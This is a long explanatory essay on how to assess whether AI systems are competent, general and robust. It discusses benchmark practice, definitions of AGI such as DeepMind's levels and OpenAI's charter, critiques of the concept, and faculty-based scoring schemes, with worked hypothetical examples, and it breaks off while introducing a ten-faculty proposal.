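# How to judge whether AI systems have become robust and generally competent

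## What does it mean to call an AI system competent, general or robust?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. For most of the field's history, one system did one job. Large language models changed this. They learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text, and a single model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry. Many now also act as agents, meaning that they take a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, to reach a goal. (Usage of the word varies: OpenAI's definition turns on completing tasks independently and Anthropic's on a model directing its own steps, as Lassiter and Bent note in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).)

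People disagree about how good AI systems have become, partly over facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use the same words for different properties. An engineer who has seen a model prove a theorem and an accountant who has seen it misread a spreadsheet can reach opposite verdicts even though both accurately report what they saw.

### Competence, generality and robustness

Competence is how well a system performs a given task, usually compared with a stated group of people. A program may translate better than first-year language students but much worse than court interpreters, so "human-level" means little without a specified comparison group.

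Generality is the range of tasks that a system can perform or learn to perform. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it as the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and kinds of task, and treats it as a matter of degree. The term can refer to the skills a system already has or to its capacity to acquire new ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call these actual and potential generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. A system could have a wide range of skills but little capacity to acquire new ones.

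Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs, tools or surroundings change, or when someone tries to make the system fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering and turn it into a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, with a ceiling of 1.

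An agent whose score drops from 80% to 60% when somebody rewords its instructions has a robustness to rewording of 0.75, the second score divided by the first. The researchers apply the same ratio to faulty tools and altered data formats, but not to deliberate attacks. They treat robustness as one part of reliability, which also includes succeeding consistently, failing predictably and keeping errors small.

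None of these properties guarantees another. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, attributes those early models' breadth to their training. Predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so the range of things one can ask of such a model becomes open-ended.

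Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the separation a mathematical form. They line up tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plot the share of tasks that a system solves at each level, ψ(*h*). Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Generality depends on the shape of the curve. It is highest when the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so that the curve falls in a single step. It is low when successes and failures are scattered across easy and hard tasks. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) compares two systems, one perfect only up to difficulty 5 and the other only up to difficulty 2. Both are as general as the measure allows, but the first is more capable. In real results from 25 letter-sequence puzzles, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that one human participant had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program.

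Whether a system looks general or specialized depends a good deal on how task difficulty is measured. A system that proved theorems but miscounted the chairs in a photograph would look like a specialist if tasks were ranked by how hard people find them, but it might not if they were ranked by how much computation they require.

A system can be broad and strong on average without being robust. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that most coped well with injected tool failures, but many lost accuracy when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were also often at least as consistent from one attempt to the next as larger ones. The properties are still related, since robustness generally improved with model size in the same tests, and a system that succeeded at every task under all conditions would be competent, general and robust. But when a system falls short of that, having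 one of these properties does not establish that it has another.

### How a test works

Most evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Testing practice is less settled than the precision of published scores suggests. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gave a fuller account of the steps involved in testing. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators representing nine countries and the European Union.

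An evaluator first states what the test should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, then selects relevant tasks and decides how to score them. If an answer is a number or a piece of code, a program can check it. Longer answers need a rubric, a written list of what a response must contain, which a person or another language model applies. The network advises evaluators to compare a model's grading with human grading on a sample. It also warns that, because automatic scoring is convenient, evaluators can drift into testing what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know.

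A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks as the AI system. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is poor or remarkable.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during the test, and it can greatly affect the score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are correct, but the first allows an even comparison between companies, while the second is closer to the most the model can do.

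Evaluators can legitimately adjust a harness or a set of instructions to bring out a model's best work, provided they make the adjustments on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. The network counts using the same tasks for both among the most common and consequential mistakes.

Evaluators also need to run each task more than once, because chance affects scores. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and some variation remains even when an evaluator sets that randomness to zero, because of how the provider's computers process many requests together. A system with a 60% probability of success on each of 100 tasks will score 55 or lower, or 65 or higher, in about one run out of three.

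Finally, evaluators have to reduce these results to a single figure. An average describes typical performance, which is probably what a person choosing a drafting assistant wants to know, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues keep their measure of harm out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Aviation regulators instead limit how often the worst outcomes happen, with a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

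A benchmark is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which can raise the model's score above what it would achieve on unseen tasks.

### Three systems with the same score

Suppose a company tests three AI systems, Alder, Birch and Cedar, as office assistants. The test has 100 tasks, 20 in each of five kinds of work: bookkeeping, translation, scheduling, contract review and customer complaints. Each system attempts every task five times and succeeds in 300 of its 500 attempts, for a score of 60%.

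Alder completes every bookkeeping, translation and scheduling task on every attempt, and fails every contract review and complaints task. Birch succeeds on three out of five attempts at each task. Cedar always solves the 12 easiest tasks of each kind and never solves the other eight. The company then repeats the test with reworded instructions and a different date format. Alder and Birch score the same, but Cedar now solves only three tasks of each kind.

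| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Score on its weakest kind of work | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Score after the conditions change | 60% | 60% | 15% |

Alder is narrow, Birch is inconsistent and Cedar is brittle, but the average does not show any of this. On the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use, Cedar's robustness is 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25, while the others score 1. They measure consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A system that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Alder and Cedar score 1, and Birch scores 0.04.

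Which system is best depends on the buyer. A firm that needs only bookkeeping and translation could already use Alder. Birch solves every task at least once in five attempts, so it would suit an office where somebody can recognise a good answer and ask again. The same results would put Birch first, with 100%, if one success were enough to count a task as solved, and last, with zero, if all five attempts had to succeed.

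Breaking results down by kind of work helps, but it can mislead readers about which system is more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues construct two agents that both average 0.625 on six groups of questions. The first gets some answers right in every group, while the second fails two groups completely, so the first looks more general. Sorting the same questions by difficulty reverses that impression. The second agent is dependable on easy questions and weak only on hard ones, whereas the first is erratic at every level of difficulty and always fails one subject that had been spread across the groups. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue more generally that two systems with the same mean are not equivalent if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Yet their own first definition of generality is an average over tasks, and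 it cannot tell such systems apart until they add a measure of how success varies with difficulty.

### Where the term AGI came from

The contrast between breadth and strength underlies the best-known term in this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland on the military dangers of new technology. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a factory or piloting an aircraft.

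Gubrud's paper had little influence on the field's vocabulary. The term spread separately, as Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

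The editors wanted a term that contrasted with narrow AI, which does one job. The writer Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue, a computer that played chess extremely well. Philosophers also used "strong AI" in a different sense, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel had reservations about the new term too, since "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", and he separately proposed a formal distinction between the generality of an intelligence and its degree.

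Popular usage has since blurred that distinction. Musser describes how people came to conflate generality with superhuman ability, and Agüera y Arcas says some now use "AGI" to ask whether a machine is conscious. AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but current systems still lack faculties that others treat as essential. The AGI Society pointed out that company leaders named no definition or test when they announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

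### What a full judgement must answer

Anyone who calls a system generally competent should say what range of tasks they mean, who chose those tasks, and which people's performance sets the standard. It matters whether the system can learn a task nobody prepared it for, and how much practice it needs to do so. For practical use, it also matters how long the system can work without help and whether an employer would accept the result.

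Trust in a system also depends on whether it succeeds every time or only usually, whether it gives any warning before it fails, and how it performs when data arrive in a new format or someone tries to mislead it. The answers to all these questions depend on whether the tests measured what their designers believed they were measuring.

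## How broad and how skilled must a system be to count as general?

Many definitions of AGI specify how wide a range of tasks a system must handle and how well it must handle them. Some depend almost entirely on range. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property of generality, and they argued that language models did too. Other definitions are far stricter. One of those listed in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reserves the term for an AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, a standard no person could meet because nobody is best at everything.

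### A grid of range and skill

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rate range and skill separately. Their grid has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows for levels of performance, with examples from September 2023. They replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth is not enough if a model can attempt mathematics or programming but is not reliably correct.

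| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human labour |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, a voice assistant | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None yet |
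| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's written English with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The same percentile is therefore a much harder target on some tasks than on others, because the median patent lawyer drafts patents very well, while half of all fluent English speakers write fairly ordinary prose.

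A general system earns a level by reaching its standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better or worse on the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the percentile a system reaches on task *t*, the rule for levels 2 to 4 amounts to:

share of tasks with *p*(*t*) ≥ *x* is at least *q*

Here *x* is 50, 90 or 99, depending on the level. Morris and colleagues do not set *q*. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. Yet they also write that testers can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read strictly, that rule would require *q* to be 100%. They also do not list the tasks, and instead propose a benchmark to which testers would keep adding new ones.

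A system without a body can still be an AGI on this grid, though the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general. The psychologist Gary Marcus had proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as one of five tests for AGI, but a system could fail that test and still qualify here. Metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking and learning, are a prerequisite. A system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, because developers cannot prepare it in advance for every use that people will find for it.

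A system also does not have to be in use to earn a rating, as long as it can perform the tasks in a demonstration. But it can perform differently when ordinary people use it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but suggested that it might be only Competent in practice. Most users could not write the instructions that produced its best pictures, and some people sold such instructions.

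### OpenAI's definition, word by word

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A good deal could depend on that wording, because the charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and start assisting it. But the charter doesn't include a test, list the tasks or say which humans to compare systems with. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a later statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

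"Most" could mean more than half of all occupations, tasks, working hours or wages. Suppose that desk work takes up 45% of a country's working hours but earns 60% of its wages. A system that outperformed people at all desk work and nothing else would pass if OpenAI counted wages but fail if it counted hours. The work that counts as valuable has also changed somewhat since 2018, because when software takes over a kind of work, the price of that work tends to fall and people move to other jobs.

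"Economically valuable" leaves out whatever the market does not price, such as a parent's unpaid childcare. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as abilities that may lack a well-defined economic value, although they grant that book sales or a manager's success may reflect them indirectly. Much paid work is also physical, so a literal reading might require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. They also object that economic value depends on somebody using the system. That criticism seems too strong, because a program can outperform bookkeepers before any firm has permission to use it.

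Whether a system "outperforms" humans depends on which humans it is compared with and what is measured. A system might beat the median bookkeeper but not the best one, or it might make slightly more mistakes but cost a hundredth as much. Morris and colleagues give little explanation for matching OpenAI's definition to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. The charter's wording fits a comparison with the median worker equally well, which would place the definition two levels lower.

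"Highly autonomous" could describe what a system is able to do unsupervised or how its owner chooses to use it. If it means the latter, an AGI would no longer count as one once its owner added an approval step. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by rating autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from work done without AI to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less of it.

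### Degrees of generality

The grid's two columns measure range only coarsely. The narrow column includes both a Go program that can do nothing else and a self-driving car, which has to steer, plan a route and anticipate other drivers. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel call the grid a valuable starting point, but add that anyone forecasting an agent's impact needs to know *how* narrow or general it is. They propose five degrees of generality above a null value, G.0, and use them to rate four systems.

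| Degree | Range | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

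The scale separates specialised systems well but is less useful for language models, because G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to almost half of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same degree of generality, although they rated Claude higher on autonomy, on its power to affect its surroundings and on the complexity of the goals it could pursue. They also speak of "mastery" and operating "successfully" without saying how good a system must be, which the rows of the grid were designed to specify.

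### One system, several verdicts

Elm is a hypothetical office assistant with no robot body. Testers give it 100 non-physical tasks, ten in each of ten domains. In seven domains, Elm does better than 95% of skilled adults on every task, and in an eighth it does better than 60% of them. In the other two, spatial reasoning and knowing when to ask for help, it does better than 60% of skilled adults on eight of the 20 tasks and performs like a beginner on the other 12. Because Elm often carries on when it should ask a question, an employee approves its work before it goes out.

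For the charter definition, suppose the 100 tasks evenly represent desk work in the country described above, where desk work accounts for 45% of hours and 60% of wages.

| Definition | Reading | Elm's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of levels | "Most" means over 50% of tasks | 70% at Expert standard | Expert AGI |
| Grid of levels | "Most" means at least 80% | 88% at Competent standard | Competent AGI |
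| Grid of levels | "Most" means at least 90% | 100% at Emerging standard | Emerging AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Beats the median worker, by wages | 53% of wages | Passes on performance |
| OpenAI's charter | Beats the median worker, by hours | 40% of hours | Fails |
| OpenAI's charter | Beats 90% of workers, by wages | 42% of wages | Fails |
| Degrees of generality | Ten domains | Succeeds in 8 of 10 | G.4 |
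| Degrees of generality | Each weak domain split into five | Succeeds in 8 of 18 | G.3 |

Elm's abilities are the same in every row, but its rating on the grid falls by two levels as the required share of tasks rises from half to nine-tenths. If testers also made every metacognitive task compulsory, Elm would stay at Emerging whatever share they chose for the rest, because it has trouble asking for help. Under the charter, Elm might fail even where its share of wages is high enough, because the approval step makes up for a real weakness and the company could not safely remove it. The degrees of generality depend on where the testers draw the lines between domains, not on wages or supervision.

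Faced with such conflicting verdicts, some researchers conclude that the concept itself is at fault.

### Does the verdict depend on the mix of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it makes no sense to call a system an AGI without further qualification. The claim has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. Majumdar then lists nine requirements, among them transfer between tasks, robustness and obedience to constraints. The requirement of breadth is:

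P(performance on a task drawn from *μ* ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The symbol *μ* stands for the mix of tasks, *θ* for the passing score and *δ* for the largest share of tasks that a system may fail under the definition. If *δ* is 10%, a system must pass at least 90% of the tasks it meets.

Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks by taking one task that a system does well and another that it does badly. The system qualifies in a world containing only the first task and fails in a world containing only the second. The proof is correct, but neither world contains a range of tasks, so it doesn't show that two reasonable descriptions of human work would give different verdicts. Another of Majumdar's theorems covers a case in which the mix makes no difference. On a finite list of tasks, the lowest average that any mix can produce equals the system's score on its worst task, so a system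 whose worst score is above the threshold passes under every mix.

Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix can destroy generality. The proof blends the original mix with a task that the system always fails, until failures exceed the tolerated share. But the blend has to contain more of that task than *δ*, so with a tolerance of 10% the change is not arbitrarily small. The size of the change needed depends on how close the system already is to the limit. At that tolerance, disqualifying a system that fails 2% of tasks takes a shift of at least eight percentage points, but if the system already fails 9.9%, a shift of just over a tenth of a point can be enough.

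The theorem on robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar concludes that a system fails the requirement if some change of conditions harms its performance on any nonzero share of tasks, but this follows only if the definition tolerates no failures. If the definition tolerates failures on up to 5% of tasks and rewording harms performance on 3%, the system still meets the requirement.

The most ambitious argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. Majumdar infers that no procedure can examine the description of any agent and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. Even if that is right, an evaluator could still test a particular agent on a sample of tasks and estimate its failure rate. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies, because it concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget.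 For a finite list of tasks, an evaluator could therefore in principle run the agent on each one.

Majumdar's demand for detail is still sound. A car's fuel economy also depends on the mix of city and motorway driving, so regulators publish the mix they use. Majumdar accepts that strong claims about AGI become meaningful once the speaker specifies the tasks, measure and budget. The same applies to predictions of when AGI will arrive, which Majumdar calls category errors when they omit those details.

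### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to using humans as the yardstick for generality. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard, but chess is the easier of the two for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write. On this view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

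Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

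They are probably right that human abilities are only a sliver of what is possible, but their conclusion does not follow, because none of the three threshold definitions requires success at all possible problems. The grid and the degrees of generality refer to tasks that people do, and OpenAI's definition refers to work that people pay for. A general hospital is still general even though it does not treat animals. Similarly, that sliver is still broad enough to include medicine, plumbing and music.

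Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share much of their structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Their better argument is that, with a fixed amount of computing power, a system built only to fold proteins will probably do so better than one that must also fold laundry, unless the broader system contains its own specialist part. That may be good engineering advice, but it does not make AGI impossible. A collection of specialists behind one interface could meet any of the thresholds above, because they depend only on what a system can do.

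In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Speed is easier to define than general competence, but somebody still has to decide which skills to time. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and translation in a week, and another does the opposite, their ranking depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human reach only if they have "utility", a term they deliberately leave undefined. Majumdar's point about the mix of tasks therefore also applies to their measure.

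### Vague terms can have clear cases

Many useful words lack an exact threshold. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. The cases in between are uncertain because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", as the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce put it in a 1902 dictionary entry quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This uncertainty does not come from ignorance, so counting the hairs more carefully would not resolve it.

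The same reply answers much of the case against AGI. AlphaGo is clearly not general under any of the three definitions. A system that surpassed the best specialists at every task, including physical ones, and that learned new tasks and worked without supervision would clearly be general under all of them. Neither verdict requires a precise value for *q*, just as small changes in the mix of tasks do not change the verdict on a system far from the limit.

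Elm is harder to judge, and only partly because "most" is vague. Asking whether 88% of tasks is enough is like asking how many hairs make a person bald, but people can also disagree about whether wages should matter at all, which is a different kind of dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares "general intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy. People use these terms to praise as well as to describe, so they can agree on the facts and still dispute whether the term applies. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, their critics largely accepted their account of what the model had done but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence.

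More test results cannot settle such a dispute, but people can agree on criteria for a particular purpose and then test systems against them. To use the grid of levels this way, they first need a list of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to provide one, starting from the separate mental abilities that make up human cognition.

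## Can general ability be measured one mental faculty at a time?

Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring people's mental abilities, and some AI researchers have borrowed their methods to measure progress towards AGI. These researchers divide human thinking into about ten abilities, test an AI system on each and profile its strengths and weaknesses. But the list comes from a theory of how mental abilities are related in people, and they may be related differently in machines.

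### The structure of human abilities

When many people take many different tests, their scores are correlated across tests. For example, people who are good at picturing a rotated shape are usually also good at picturing how a flat pattern folds into a cube. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Psychologists take each group of tests as a sign of an underlying ability.

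The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, described in an appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), organises mental abilities into three layers. The bottom layer contains over 80 narrow abilities. The middle layer groups them into 16 broad ones, including visual processing, short-term memory and fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological literature, since psychologists already had a definition of the term.

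### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned CHC into a test for machines. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". But a full score requires mastering everything on the list, from calculus to keeping a musical beat, and many university graduates would fall short of that.

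The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. It leaves out touch and movement because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure only mental abilities. They do not present the score as a prediction of which jobs AI will automate.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
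| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation yesterday was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
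| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These tasks are examples, and a system can't earn full marks just by solving them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a system must be able to do and ask graders to check it by hand with the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise graders to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. Such a list should stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark, but it relies more on judgement, and they accept that different graders could arrive at different scores.

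GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points were for sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. In other areas, scores varied within a single ability. In the hearing tests, GPT-5 earned every point for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. In the retrieval tests, both models produced ideas fluently but earned none of the four points for accuracy, because they frequently made up facts.

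The most striking result is the zero for storing long-term memories. The tests include remembering a user's preferences, following a procedure learned earlier in the week and recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, because a model that cannot store new experience must relearn the context in every interaction. Developers often work around this by giving the model a very long input, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They expect this one to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks, and think it makes a system look more general than it is.

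Giving the ten abilities equal weight affects the total, though not by very much for GPT-5. Leaving out any one of them and rescaling the rest would give GPT-5 a total between 52% and 63%.

All these scores date from 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November. At least one part of the profile is probably out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. But the contest entries were not general chatbots, so their scores cannot simply replace GPT-5's.

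### When an average hides a gap

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score could mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would be severely limited in practice. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each faculty alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should change. General intelligence, on this view, requires adequate ability in every essential area, much as the weakest component limits what an engine can do. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean:

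M_p = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*_i^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *n* is the number of abilities, *s*_i is the score on each one, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

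Suppose one system scores 57 on all ten abilities, while another scores 63.3 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth.

| Value of *p* | Ten scores of 57 | Nine scores of 63.3 and one of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 57 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 51 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 57 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 57 | 0 |

The even system scores 57 whatever the value of *p*. The uneven system has the same arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is 0 because at least one of its scores is 0.

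Fourati does not pick one value of *p*, because low values reduce almost any uneven profile to nothing and high values hide serious gaps. The proposed measure is the average of M_p over all values from −1 to 1:

½ ∫ M_p d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

On this measure, the even system in the example still scores 57, and the uneven one scores about 23. Fourati also applied the measure to the two OpenAI models, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

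| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati gets 16% because the calculation replaces every zero with one-millionth of full marks. A replacement a hundred times smaller would have given about 10%. The final figure of 24% is less sensitive to this choice, and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

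But a small change in the weakest score can change Fourati's measure a lot. If graders had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 58% to 59%, while Fourati's measure would have roughly doubled, from 24% to 49%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether graders judge an ability to be absent or merely very poor, and their scoring is too coarse to distinguish the two with confidence.

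The score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati takes geometric means within each ability as well, GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60% to almost nothing, because it scores zero on skills such as rhythm. Fourati concludes that even 24% is generous. But an adult who was blind from birth would score 0 for visual processing, so Fourati's measure would put that person below 40% even with perfect marks for the other nine abilities, and few would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence.

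Fourati offers some outside support for the stricter figures. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's stricter figure of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's stricter figure of 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a set of difficult reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the designers made the questions, and a slightly easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

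The objection to the arithmetic mean is still a good one, but one stricter formula may not suit every purpose, because a missing ability can ruin one job and make no difference to another. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean as well.

### Comparing machines with a sample of people

In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They drew on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting distraction). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

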